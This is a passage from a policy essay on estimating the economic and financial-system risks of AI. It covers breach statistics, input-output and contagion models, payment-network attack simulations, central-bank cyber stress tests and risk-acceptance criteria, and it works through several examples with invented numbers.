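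Public counts are harder to use. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily average rose from under seven to about 52, and AI may have played a part in many of the breaches. This increase is a serious warning, but it doesn't mean that losses grew by the same factor.

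A report shows that an organisation has told the regulator about a breach, but not whether the intruder stopped a service or copied an old mailing list. If 600 of 830 reports came from customers whose data was exposed in one supplier's breach, the reports would describe at most 231 breaches. News of an attack may also prompt companies to look for intruders who got in months earlier. Some breaches go unreported because the victims never notice them or keep quiet.

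An assessor can still learn from a jump in reports despite these doubts. Suppose the assessor initially thought there was a 50% chance that serious attacks had tripled, and judged such a jump to be four times as likely if they had tripled than if they had not. The jump should then raise that probability to 80%. The factor of four is also a judgement, but stating it lets other people challenge it.

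Financial data have similar limits. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a Verizon report that recorded 3,809 incidents in financial services, of which 1,300 were confirmed breaches. Counting every incident as a breach would overstate the number of breaches almost threefold. Dividing breaches by incidents also wouldn't give the success rate of attacks, because many failed attempts never enter such records. The paper reports finding no public source with complete data on how many large financial firms suffer AI-enabled attacks.

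Reported losses also differ from total damage. The FBI received complaints of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, according to Anterola and colleagues. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year. The second figure is about 30 times the first partly because it covers the whole world and includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, so the ratio doesn't measure how much victims underreport their losses.

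### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics of quantification worry that a number will seem more certain than the evidence justifies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". It notes that some risks, such as loss of control, have no relevant historical data, and that one risk may consist of many interacting scenarios. The RAND team that studied global catastrophes for the US government had similar doubts and gave no probability for AI. In the payments example, if a minister's briefing gives the yearly chance as 21% but omits the range of 6% to 45%, the minister may never learn that nobody has tested the backups.

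Decisions about a risk can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government declines to spend €10 million a year on a backup that would prevent a €500 million loss. If it weighs only the expected costs, it is acting as though the yearly chance of the loss were below 2%. Officials who had to write that figure down might notice that it is lower than all their specialists' estimates, even though those estimates differ.

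Rules about what a model can do also depend on estimates of likelihood, even when those estimates are unstated. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the AI company Magic set its cyber risk threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Choosing ten instead of five requires some estimate of how many more attacks would follow and how many would succeed. The threshold doesn't include that estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

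Broad bands like those in Britain's National Risk Register do not remove the uncertainty either. Over the register's two-year period for malicious acts, the range in the payments example becomes 11% to 70%, which falls across the top two bands.

Murray and colleagues give the best reason for publishing numbers, which is that specialists can use them to find exactly where they disagree. Two people who call a risk "serious" may not realise that one expects it every three years and the other every 50. This works only if assessors publish each step of the estimate, its range and whether it is a guess. For the payment provider, that would mean reporting a yearly chance of 6% to 45% and explaining that the whole range comes from one assumption about backups, which the provider could test.

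## Estimating how losses spread through the economy

Even a well-founded estimate of how often payments might stop doesn't show how much a stoppage would cost. Much of the cost can fall on firms far from the original failure. For example, a bakery that has never bought an AI product could lose a day's sales because its card terminal doesn't work, and the mill that supplies it could then lose an order for flour.

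Assessors use different models depending on how the losses spread. They use input-output models to trace lost output from industry to industry, and contagion models to trace unpaid debts and falling prices through the financial system. For harms that build up over years, such as job losses, they need macroeconomic scenarios.

### From one industry to the next

National statisticians publish tables of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed a model that uses these tables to calculate how a change in demand for one industry's products affects the other industries. Risk analysts later adapted it to disruptions as the inoperability input-output model. Inoperability is the share of planned output that an industry fails to produce, so 0 means it produces everything planned and 1 means it produces nothing.

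Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence*, a Norwegian defence research note, gives the model as one equation:

q = A∗q + c∗

- q lists the inoperability of every industry once the disruption has spread.
- c∗ lists the initial shock, as a share of each industry's planned output. Strictly, it measures a fall in demand, so analysts represent a broken supplier as if its customers had been forced to stop buying.
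- A∗ is a table of dependencies. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of industry j's inoperability that passes directly to industry i.

The solution is q = (I − A∗)⁻¹c∗, where I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has two sectors. Digital services normally produce £1 billion a day, and everything else produces £8 billion. A fault in a widely used AI model stops 10% of digital services. Digital services depend on the rest of the economy with a weight of 0.2, and the rest depends on them with a weight of 0.5:

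Digital services: q₁ = 0.2q₂ + 0.10

Rest of the economy: q₂ = 0.5q₁

The losses build up in rounds. The initial 10% loss in digital services causes a 5% loss in the rest of the economy, half as large. That causes a further 1% loss in digital services, which causes a further 0.5% loss in the rest, and so on. Each round is a tenth the size of the one before, so the losses total 11.1% for digital services and 5.6% for the rest.

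Digital services, where the fault occurred, lose £0.11 billion a day. The rest of the economy loses £0.44 billion, which is four-fifths of the £0.56 billion total. The direct loss is £0.10 billion a day. These figures measure lost output, which counts the flour in a loaf of bread twice, once as flour and again as part of the loaf. If half of output is value added, the loss of GDP is £0.28 billion a day.

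### Where the weights come from

The result depends heavily on the weight of 0.5. This weight means that if digital services failed completely, the rest of the economy would directly lose half its output.

The weight of 0.5 has to be a judgement by experts about how well firms would cope, because an assessor couldn't get it from national accounts. In the accounts-based version of the model, the weight would be the share of the rest of the economy's output that digital services buy. Digital services produce only £1 billion a day, so they can hardly buy more than £1 billion of the other £8 billion, and the weight has to stay below 0.125. That version measures what suppliers lose when digital firms stop ordering from them, but not what a shop loses when its card terminal stops working.

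Sellevåg recommends asking the people who run each service how an outage elsewhere would affect them, which depends on how long the outage lasts. In the note's fictitious case of 13 sectors and an outage of six to twelve hours, air transport's dependence on satellites has the largest weight, 0.3, and finance's dependence on electricity has a weight of only 0.1. A weight of 0.5 would suit a longer outage, or an economy with few alternatives. The table shows what happens in the fictitious case when only this weight changes.

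| Weight of the rest's dependence on digital services | Loss in digital services | Loss in the rest | Total loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.1% | 0.5% | £0.14 billion |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 1.0% | £0.18 billion |
| 0.3 | 10.6% | 3.2% | £0.36 billion |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 5.6% | £0.56 billion |

### What the model ignores

The basic model overestimates losses because it leaves out substitution and inventories. When cards fail, shops may be able to accept cash, and when an AI provider fails, firms may be able to switch to another. A factory with two weeks of parts in its warehouse can keep working when a supplier stops. Barker and Santos have extended the model to include inventories.

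Panic and slow recovery, by contrast, increase losses. Customers who hear that cards have stopped working may empty the cash machines, and fixed weights can't capture this effect. The basic equation also gives only the loss per day, not the number of days it lasts. In the invented case, suppose engineers repair the fault after one day, but the daily loss then shrinks by only a tenth each day as firms clear backlogs and correct records. About 4% of the first day's loss remains after a month, and the total comes to £5.6 billion, compared with £0.56 billion if the loss had ended with the repair.

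A dynamic version of the model adds a recovery rate for each industry. In Sellevåg's fictitious case, the outage lasts twelve hours, but the sectors hit indirectly suffer most between 40 and 80 hours after it starts. An attack on finance does more damage than one on electricity during the outage but less over the whole recovery, so an assessor who counted losses only until service returned would rank the two threats in the wrong order.

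The model is also linear, so a shock ten times as large does ten times the damage. If all digital services failed in the invented case, the model would put their loss at 111%, which is impossible. Analysts who take their weights from national accounts often limit the initial shock to 10% because a large disruption changes how industries depend on one another. Some input-output specialists doubt that the model adds anything to Leontief's original, and *Return of the inoperability* (Okuyama and Yu, 2019) describes the dispute.

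Estimates of indirect losses can depend more on the choice of model than on the data. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) estimates the indirect cost of the blackouts that followed Hurricane Ian in 2022. It measures the lost power in three ways (households cut off, electricity not supplied, and the dimming of lights seen from satellites) and runs each measure through three models. The nine results for the United States ranged from $29 million to $14.1 billion, a nearly 500-fold difference.

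With the measurement held fixed, switching models changed the estimate by a factor of about 130, compared with less than four for switching measurements within the same model. The inoperability model gave the lowest estimates because it treated electricity as one purchase among many and followed the damage only to suppliers. A "critical input" model, in which a 1% loss of electricity stops 1% of production in every industry, gave the highest.

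An assessor can estimate the losses when firms lose access to AI either from how much they spend on it or by assuming that it is a critical input they can't operate without. Most firms spend little on AI, so the first method will always give a small loss. If a firm can't send invoices or approve loans without AI, the second is more accurate for that firm, at least for the first few days. The assessor should therefore identify such firms before refining anything else, and publish both figures if they can't be identified.

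### Debts that go unpaid

Financial losses also spread through payment obligations. Eisenberg and Noe published the standard model of this in 2001. *Optimization of Fire Sales and Borrowing in Systemic Risk* (Bichuch, 2018) notes that central banks and regulators have since used the model to study their own banking systems.

The model starts from what each bank owes every other and how much cash each has. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes the procedure. Assume at first that everybody pays in full. Any bank that can't do so pays out everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Its creditors then have less, so the calculation goes round again until the payments stop changing. In symbols, each bank's payment is

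pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, cᵢ + money received from other banks)

where Lᵢ is everything bank i owes and cᵢ is its cash.

In a hypothetical example, a theft leaves bank A with £60 million. It owes £80 million to bank B and £20 million to bank D, so it pays 60% of each debt, £48 million and £12 million. B has £20 million of its own and owes £75 million to bank C. With A's payment, B has £68 million instead of the £100 million it expected, so it also fails and pays the full £68 million to C. C has £10 million of its own and owes £50 million, so it can pay in full, and the chain of failures stops.

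B's owners lose their entire £25 million, C loses £7 million and D loses £8 million, which adds up to the £40 million that A was short. The debts pass the loss on without adding to it because, as *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) points out, the model assumes that bankruptcy and asset sales cost nothing. Real bankruptcies involve lawyers, delays and frozen accounts, so the basic model gives a minimum estimate of the losses.

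### Prices that fall because everyone sells

Forced sales can spread losses and make the total larger than the initial loss. *Price-mediated contagion with endogenous market liquidity* (2023) attributes much of this contagion to mark-to-market accounting, which requires firms to value assets at current market prices. When an asset's price drops, a firm that holds it reports weaker finances and may have to sell, which lowers the price again.

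Limits on borrowing work in a similar way, and *The Effects of Leverage Requirements and Fire Sales on Financial Contagion* (2015) adds them to the Eisenberg-Noe model. Suppose a bank with £50 million of capital has borrowed £950 million to hold £1 billion of bonds, and may hold no more than 20 times its capital. If bond prices fall by 1%, the bank loses £10 million, its capital falls to £40 million, and it may hold only £800 million of bonds. It has £990 million, so it must sell £190 million. If those sales lower prices by another 1%, it loses £8 million more and must sell a further £152 million.

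Everyone else who owns the bonds also loses, even if they have never dealt with the bank. Lending can interrupt the process, because a bank that can borrow for a week doesn't have to sell its bonds today. Bichuch includes such borrowing, and a model without it will overestimate the losses in a country whose central bank lends quickly.

AI agents that watch one another could add a further feedback loop. Nagaraj and Lee describe harm among such agents as "a fixed point rather than a sum", because each agent's behaviour depends on the others' and the analyst has to find the level at which they are all consistent. Suppose 4% of agents would sell on bad news alone, and each percentage point of selling they observe adds 0.6 points to the share selling. Selling settles at 4% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 10%. If nervous agents copy one another more closely and the 0.6 rises to 0.8, selling settles at 20% on the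 same news. Nobody has yet measured how strongly real agents respond to one another's selling.

### When a bank can't send payments

A cyberattack can leave healthy banks short of cash without causing a default or a price fall. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) uses records of payments between American banks to simulate an attack on one of the five most active. In the simulation, the victim can receive money but can't send any for a whole day, so cash from other banks builds up there. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day far enough below their usual level. On average, an attack impaired 31% of the network.

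When the other banks reacted by holding back their own payments, the missed payments exceeded 2.5 times daily GDP. This figure is best read as a measure of how much emergency cash a central bank might have to provide, not of lost output. If a bank repays a $1 billion loan a day late, the country produces no less that day.

Shared suppliers make the problem worse. In the working-paper version, Eisenbach and colleagues simulated disabling all the clients of one technology provider, including several large and medium-sized banks. Banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired.

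Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, turn this into a score that an authority could track. They score each financial firm's importance by its payments or assets, then score a technology provider by adding up the scores of the firms that depend on it, weighted by how much each firm relies on it. If two banks with scores of 30 and 10 each depend on a provider for half their operations, the provider scores 20. They found that Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the largest contributors to the vulnerability of the American financial system. The same method would work for an AI developer once supplier registers showed which banks use its models.

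### A $3.5 trillion scenario and a £1.9 billion attack

The best-known estimate for an attack on payments comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) gives an average loss of $3.5 trillion in world GDP over five years. The loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest of three versions to $16 trillion in the most extreme. Europe's share of the average is $962 billion. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the average loss is less than 1% of output over the five years.

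The result assumes that one successful attack disrupts business worldwide, and that the economy recovers fully by the third year. *Counting the economic cost*, published by Lloyd's, acknowledges that this is an extreme outcome, because most payment companies have their own software with "potentially few common dependencies" and an attack on all of them would have to be extremely sophisticated. This is less reassuring if payment companies come to depend on the same frontier AI models and criminals can use AI to write better exploits. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums.

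Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of occurring in the next five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of occurring in that time. The published expected loss of $140 billion matches the smaller probabilities, so it covers five years if those are five-year probabilities, but only one year if they are annual. An authority that used this estimate would need to ask which was intended.

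Real attacks have so far been much smaller. In September 2025, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), excluding any ransom, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*. The attack affected around 5,000 organisations.

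The damage was visible in national statistics. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recorded a 28.6% fall in motor vehicle manufacturing that month, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP. Part of the fall came from the restructuring of commercial vehicle plants. The ONS put the effect over the three months to September at 0.06 percentage points, roughly the one-month effect averaged over three months.

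More than half of the £1.9 billion loss fell on the carmaker itself, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain's most expensive cyber attack*. The total was less than twice the direct loss, compared with 5.6 times in the two-sector case. This difference makes sense because few other businesses need a new car on a particular day in order to open. The loss did spread to suppliers whose parts the carmaker stopped buying, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* describes. National accounts capture this kind of loss well, and the invented case with a weight of 0.05 gives a similar ratio of 1.4. Payments and AI services also spread losses to their customers, so the carmaker case is a useful minimum for them but a poor forecast.

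### Losses that take years

These models all measure a departure from normal and assume that normal will return, so none of them suits a gradual loss of clerical jobs. For slow harms like this, economists assume how quickly AI will take over different kinds of work, calculate output, wages and tax revenue year by year, and compare the results with a future in which AI stays as it is.

Comparing the same job losses over different periods can show how much speed matters. Suppose automation removes 10% of a country's jobs and everyone affected eventually finds another. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 1% of workers lose their jobs each year. If each needs six months to find work, about 0.5% of the workforce is unemployed because of AI at any time. If the losses happen over two years, 5% of workers lose their jobs each year. With so many people searching at once, finding work might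 take a year, and AI-related unemployment would reach 5% of the workforce.

Forecasts differ mainly in how much human work they assume AI can take over. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of no more than 0.66% over the decade. This forecast is optimistic about harm, because AI that takes over so few tasks can't displace many people quickly, though economists often call it pessimistic because the productivity gain is so small.

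Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, considered a future in which machines can do everything people can. They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that machines automate the simplest first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can keep rising indefinitely. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse even as output grows. Wages can fall sooner if automation spreads faster than companies can build the machines and premises that make the remaining workers productive.

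Acemoglu's inputs came from early experiments with chatbots, before agents could finish long tasks unaided, so his figure of 4.6% of tasks now looks low. The method still works with new inputs. If AI cut costs by 30% in 30% of tasks, productivity would rise by about 9%. Korinek and Suh's gloomier result depends on machines matching people at everything, including work that customers may prefer a person to do. An assessor can't settle this disagreement, but can run a mild and a severe scenario, state the share of tasks assumed in each, and check every year which scenario is closer to actual hiring and wages.

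### Matching models to routes

| Route | Most suitable model | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model fails or disappears | Inoperability model with expert-judged weights and a recovery time | Errors that do damage before anyone notices them |
| Cyberattack | Simulation of payments for banks, inoperability model for other industries | Loss of public confidence |
| Agents react alike | Forced-sales model with agents that respond to one another | Investors who profit by buying when others sell |
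| AI investment collapses | Debt and forced-sales models, then a macroeconomic forecast | Customers who lose their AI service when its developer fails |
| Rapid job losses | Automation scenarios | Hardship in particular towns and occupations |
| Pressure from another state | Inoperability model, if the state cuts off a service | Concessions made under threat |
| Theft and copying | Macroeconomic scenario of lost sales and investment | Attacks using the stolen model |

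Adding up the results would not give a reliable figure for the total damage AI could do. A fall in share prices, a delayed payment, a lost sale and a lost year of GDP growth may all be expressed in pounds, but they measure different things. Even within one model, adding can count a loss twice. In the example of the four banks, unpaid debts total £47 million (£40 million at A and £7 million at B), although only £40 million was ever missing.

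Some losses overlap, so adding them together overstates the total. Suppose a cyberattack would stop 60% of card payments for a day, and a fault in a fraud-screening model would also stop 60%. If both happened on the same day, the sum would be 120% of payments. If each hit payments at random, 84% would fail, because 36% would be hit by both.

Other losses are larger when shocks coincide. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated their simulation for the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February and early March 2020, an attack on one of the five largest banks would have done about 50% more damage to the payment network than in the rest of that year, because banks were sending more payments and had less cash to spare. Attackers may also choose such moments, so a crisis could raise both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it causes.

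Simulating whole years gives a better estimate of total losses than adding up the losses from separate events. For each simulated year, a computer randomly selects which events happen, with attacks more likely when markets are already under strain. It then calculates the GDP lost from all of them together. Suppose a market collapse alone costs £10 billion and a cyberattack alone costs £2 billion, but the same attack during a collapse costs £3 billion. The total loss in a year with both is £13 billion, not £12 billion.

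## Testing resilience with stress tests and crisis exercises

Modelling how losses spread requires assumptions about how firms would behave, such as how quickly they would change supplier or whether they would hold back payments. In a stress test, an authority instead gives firms a severe scenario and has them work out what they would do. Their answers can also show that their plans are incompatible. For example, twelve banks might each plan to move to the same second AI provider if their main one fails, when that provider has spare capacity for only three. A supervisor who read any one of the plans could reasonably approve it, but at least nine would fail if all twelve banks had to switch at once.

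### Kinds of test

In a capital stress test, banks calculate how much they would lose in a scenario such as a deep recession, and whether they would have enough capital left. The results are sums of money, so an authority can compare banks and add up their losses. These tests work well for assessing a collapse in AI investment, but they don't measure whether a bank could still send payments, which can fail even when the bank has plenty of capital.

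Authorities therefore also run operational tests, often against an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption of an important service that a firm or authority will accept. If the tolerance for card payments is one day and a bank needs three days to restore its records, more capital won't help the bank meet the tolerance.

Operational tests follow two main designs, as Baudino (2026) explains in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*. In a firm-focused test, each bank assumes that it alone has been attacked. Supervisors can compare many banks this way, but they can't see how problems would spread. In a system-focused test, the shock hits the whole sector, and a smaller group of firms, usually volunteers, discuss their responses together.

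Both designs rely mostly on what firms say they would do. In an attack simulation, specialists instead try to break into a firm's live systems, which can expose weaknesses that its managers don't know about. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts Britain's version, CBEST, with the American preference for tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. But the specialists can't shut down a country's payments to study the effects.

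The Bank of England's first "system-wide exploratory scenario" exercise included many types of financial firm and examined how its scenario would affect important markets, rather than how resilient each participant was, according to A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise*. The second, now under way, covers lending and investment outside public markets, and its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies. AI is one possible subject for the third, but officials have not yet decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

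In a crisis exercise, authorities practise their own part, such as deciding who may close a market and what to tell the public. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, approved tabletop drills on frontier AI in October 2026.

### The ECB's test of 2024

The ECB ran a firm-focused test of 109 banks between January and July 2024. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB did not test prevention because stopping every attack is extremely difficult, as its supervisor Tuominen (2024) explains in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats*.

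All the banks in the ECB (2024) stress test filled in a questionnaire and supplied documents. They had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, inform customers and the police, identify the affected services, and keep operating until they had restored their data from backups. Supervisors also visited 28 of the banks, which had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked.

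The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on keeping services going after an attack, strengthen their backups and look more closely at outside suppliers, according to The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). The ECB gave each bank its own feedback but published only general findings, and it didn't change capital requirements as a result. Because each bank assumed it was the only victim, the test couldn't show whether several were counting on the same supplier for help.

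The test seems to have led banks to spend more on cyber security. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses confidential ECB data to identify "laggards", banks that had spent less on cyber security in 2020 and 2021 than their risks and other characteristics would predict. After the ECB first mentioned the test in March 2023, average spending rose by about 45%, and laggards increased theirs by about 81% relative to other banks. The number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about 41%.

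The 45% increase is the change in spending from before the announcement to after it, so it could include reactions to other events, such as the growing number of attacks. Some laggards might also have caught up anyway, since a bank that spends unusually little for two years will often spend more later. The increase was clearest among the laggards that supervisors examined most closely, which is the best evidence that the test mattered. Even so, supervisors found weaknesses at most lenders in their later annual review.

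### The Bank of England's plan for 2027

In January 2026 a committee of British MPs accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation in April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In November the Bank confirmed that it would include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational test (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

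The Bank of England has run system-focused tests of this kind since 2022. The first concerned corrupted data in retail payments, and the Financial Policy Committee used it to revise its impact tolerance for payments and settlement, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The second, in 2024, concerned the settlement of transactions between financial firms. Participants worked through a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. They were good at modelling the scenarios, but FIN, a financial regulation blog, reports that they didn't fully understand the committee's tolerance or how a disruption could make the financial system unstable.

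The 2024 test also revealed an obstacle that would be hard to find with a mathematical model. In a crisis, a bank may need to first process the payments that matter most for financial stability, even if other customers have waited longer. Firms saw their duty to treat customers fairly as a barrier to this, and the Financial Conduct Authority responded by clarifying how the duty applies.

The Bank has published less about the design of the 2027 test. The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. Under its general rules, the Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation, taking part is voluntary, and institutions it doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers. The Bank has not yet announced whether an AI developer will be among them, or which failures the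 scenario will include.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) suggests that future tests are likely to put more weight on several firms failing at once, on disruption that spreads through technology suppliers, and on how little time firms may have to react. The Bank is also considering whether critical systems need stronger backups. Firms might have to be able to rebuild these systems from blank machines in an isolated environment, or switch to a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

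In a separate exercise in December 2026, the financial authorities themselves will rehearse how to coordinate their responses to simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Two such incidents could, for example, leave the same few officials deciding whether to disconnect one bank from the payment system while trying to reassure another bank's depositors.

### A frontier AI test, step by step

An authority responsible for a whole economy could design a similar test. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the authority first chooses the functions it wants to protect, such as card payments and wages, and sets an impact tolerance of two days for each.

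The authority then writes the scenario, in which attackers exploit many software vulnerabilities in the same week while a main AI provider is unavailable. The two events could easily coincide, because the provider might run some of the same flawed software or shut down as a precaution. They would also make each other worse, since banks increasingly use AI to find and repair flaws. The authority can base the number of flaws on recent experience. The Bank of England reports that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month of 2026, about 20 times its normal rate.

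| Day | What participants learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Attackers are exploiting flaws in 12 widely used products, and patches exist for only seven | Which systems to patch, disconnect or leave running |
| Tuesday | The AI provider goes offline and can't say when it will return | Whether to switch provider, check payments by hand or let them through unchecked |
| Wednesday | Some customers see wrong balances | Whether to keep processing payments while the records are in doubt |
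| Thursday | Monthly wages fall due | Which payments to process first |
| Friday | The remaining patches arrive, and the AI provider returns at a third of its capacity | Who gets the limited capacity |

If the authority reveals the events one by one, participants can't plan on Monday for a problem they wouldn't know about until Wednesday. The authority also has to rule out assumptions that would remove the problem. In a Danish test that Baudino describes, customers first saw incorrect amounts in their accounts, and then an attack on an IT supplier made important functions unavailable for at least seven days. The banks weren't allowed to assume they could restore the systems themselves. The authority can also vary how long the AI provider is offline, for example two, five or ten days, to find when firms exceed the tolerance.

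Banks can't test all this on their own. The exercise should include payment operators, cloud companies, software suppliers, the AI provider and the competitors its customers would turn to. A payroll company, a supermarket chain and the welfare agency could describe what happens to households, while telecoms and electricity companies could point out where the scenario would affect them. The central bank has to decide whether it is taking part only as a user of the payment system or also as an emergency lender, because firms will act differently if they expect a rescue.

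The authority asks each participant which functions depend on the AI provider, how long it could manage without it, how many patches it can test in a day and whose help it would need. It should also ask for evidence. For example, a bank might say that staff can check payments for fraud by hand, but if it handles 200,000 payments a day and has 50 trained people who can each check 100, they will check only 2.5% of them.

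The first round of answers may look reassuring even if the banks could not all carry out their plans at once. Suppose ten banks each plan to hire 60 outside specialists, who would clean and restart the bank's systems in one day, well within the two-day tolerance. Together the banks would need 600 specialists, but they have all named the same few security companies, which have only 150 available.

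In the second round, the authority shows each firm the others' responses and asks everyone to revise their plans. The ten banks need 600 specialist-days of work in total. If they share the specialists equally, each bank gets 15 and takes four days to recover, so all ten exceed the tolerance. If the specialists start with the five banks that handle the most payments, each of those gets 30 and recovers in two days. The other five still finish on the fourth day, as they would under equal sharing. The banks and authorities could agree on that order in advance, but would be unlikely to do so during an attack.

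Participants will need confidentiality agreements before they share such plans. The authority should publish the general scenario, the tolerance, how many firms exceeded it in each round, their shared dependencies, and deadlines for repairs. It should leave out firms' names and technical weaknesses, which would help attackers. Firms that didn't take part could still use the findings. For example, the Bank of England published, with its 2024 results, a method any firm can use to trace how an incident might grow into a financial crisis.

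### Objections, and the supervisors' replies

A scenario can include only what its writers imagine. Supervisors, like Britain's emergency planners, reply that firms need the same backups and manual procedures whatever has stopped their systems. This argument is strong for outages but weaker for AI agents that keep working while making harmful decisions. Supervisors can also vary the scenario between tests and draw on the expertise of firms and cyber security agencies. Asking each firm what would make it exceed its tolerance can produce scenarios that supervisors hadn't considered.

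Firms can also prepare for the test rather than for a crisis. Banks in the ECB's test knew about it ten months before it began. Supervisors want firms to prepare, and a bank that replaces an outdated system is safer whatever its motive. But a bank could also spend the time polishing its documents. Authorities can make that less useful by including real recovery exercises and withholding details until the day of the test.

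AI models may change faster than authorities can publish the findings of a stress test. The Bank of England launched its current test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April 2026 and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. A frontier AI test on the same schedule would take at least 14 months. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. At least six months before the findings appeared, anyone might therefore be able to download a model as capable as the best one available when the test began.

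Supervisors can reply that firms learn from the workshops long before publication, and that restoring a database takes about the same work whichever model helped the attacker. In July 2026 the Bank also set up a forum where firms with access to advanced models share information with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. However, findings about how quickly firms need to patch could be out of date by the time other firms read them, so the authority should publish these findings within weeks and repeat that part of the test whenever a much stronger model appears.

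The public may also mistake a good result for proof of safety. Authorities generally avoid this by not giving pass marks and by treating the tests as a way to learn. Baudino warns that banks may overestimate how quickly they would recover, and describes how supervisors compare their answers with those of similar banks, request documents and challenge them in workshops. Even so, a board could read the ECB's finding that banks "have response and recovery frameworks in place" as a pass, although 81 of the 109 banks didn't have to carry out the recovery test. That mistake would be harder to make if authorities published how many firms actually restored a system and how many only described how they would do it.

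## Judging whether the risk is acceptable and acting on the result

A stress test can show that five of ten banks would need four days to recover from an attack, but not whether a country should accept that. An authority needs acceptance criteria to judge the result and legal power to act on its judgement.

### Three ways to draw the line

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes the fixed limits that nuclear regulators use in the United States and France. American operators must show that each reactor has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter, at one in 100,000.

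A fixed limit is easy to understand and hard to bargain over. But a limit on each reactor doesn't limit the total risk to the country. Fifty independent reactors, each at the American limit, would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one failure in a year. A limit on each bank or AI model has the same weakness, so an economic regulator should set the limit for the function it wants to protect, such as nationwide card payments.

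The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier hypothetical case, the estimated yearly chance of a payments stoppage ranged from 6% to 45% because nobody had tested the provider's backups. Suppose the limit is 10%. If the provider must prove that it is safe, as nuclear operators must, it can't pass without testing the backups. If the regulator must prove that the provider is dangerous, it can't act on this estimate, and the provider has a good reason never to run the test.

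Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs £12 million and prevents an expected loss of £10 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British principle would normally require it.

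This approach works even when nobody can calculate a convincing probability, because the regulator can ask what else the operator could do. But the regulator must judge each case individually, and an AI developer usually knows much more than its regulator about what is practicable. The principle would also allow a terrible risk that nobody knew how to reduce. British safety regulators therefore treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them.

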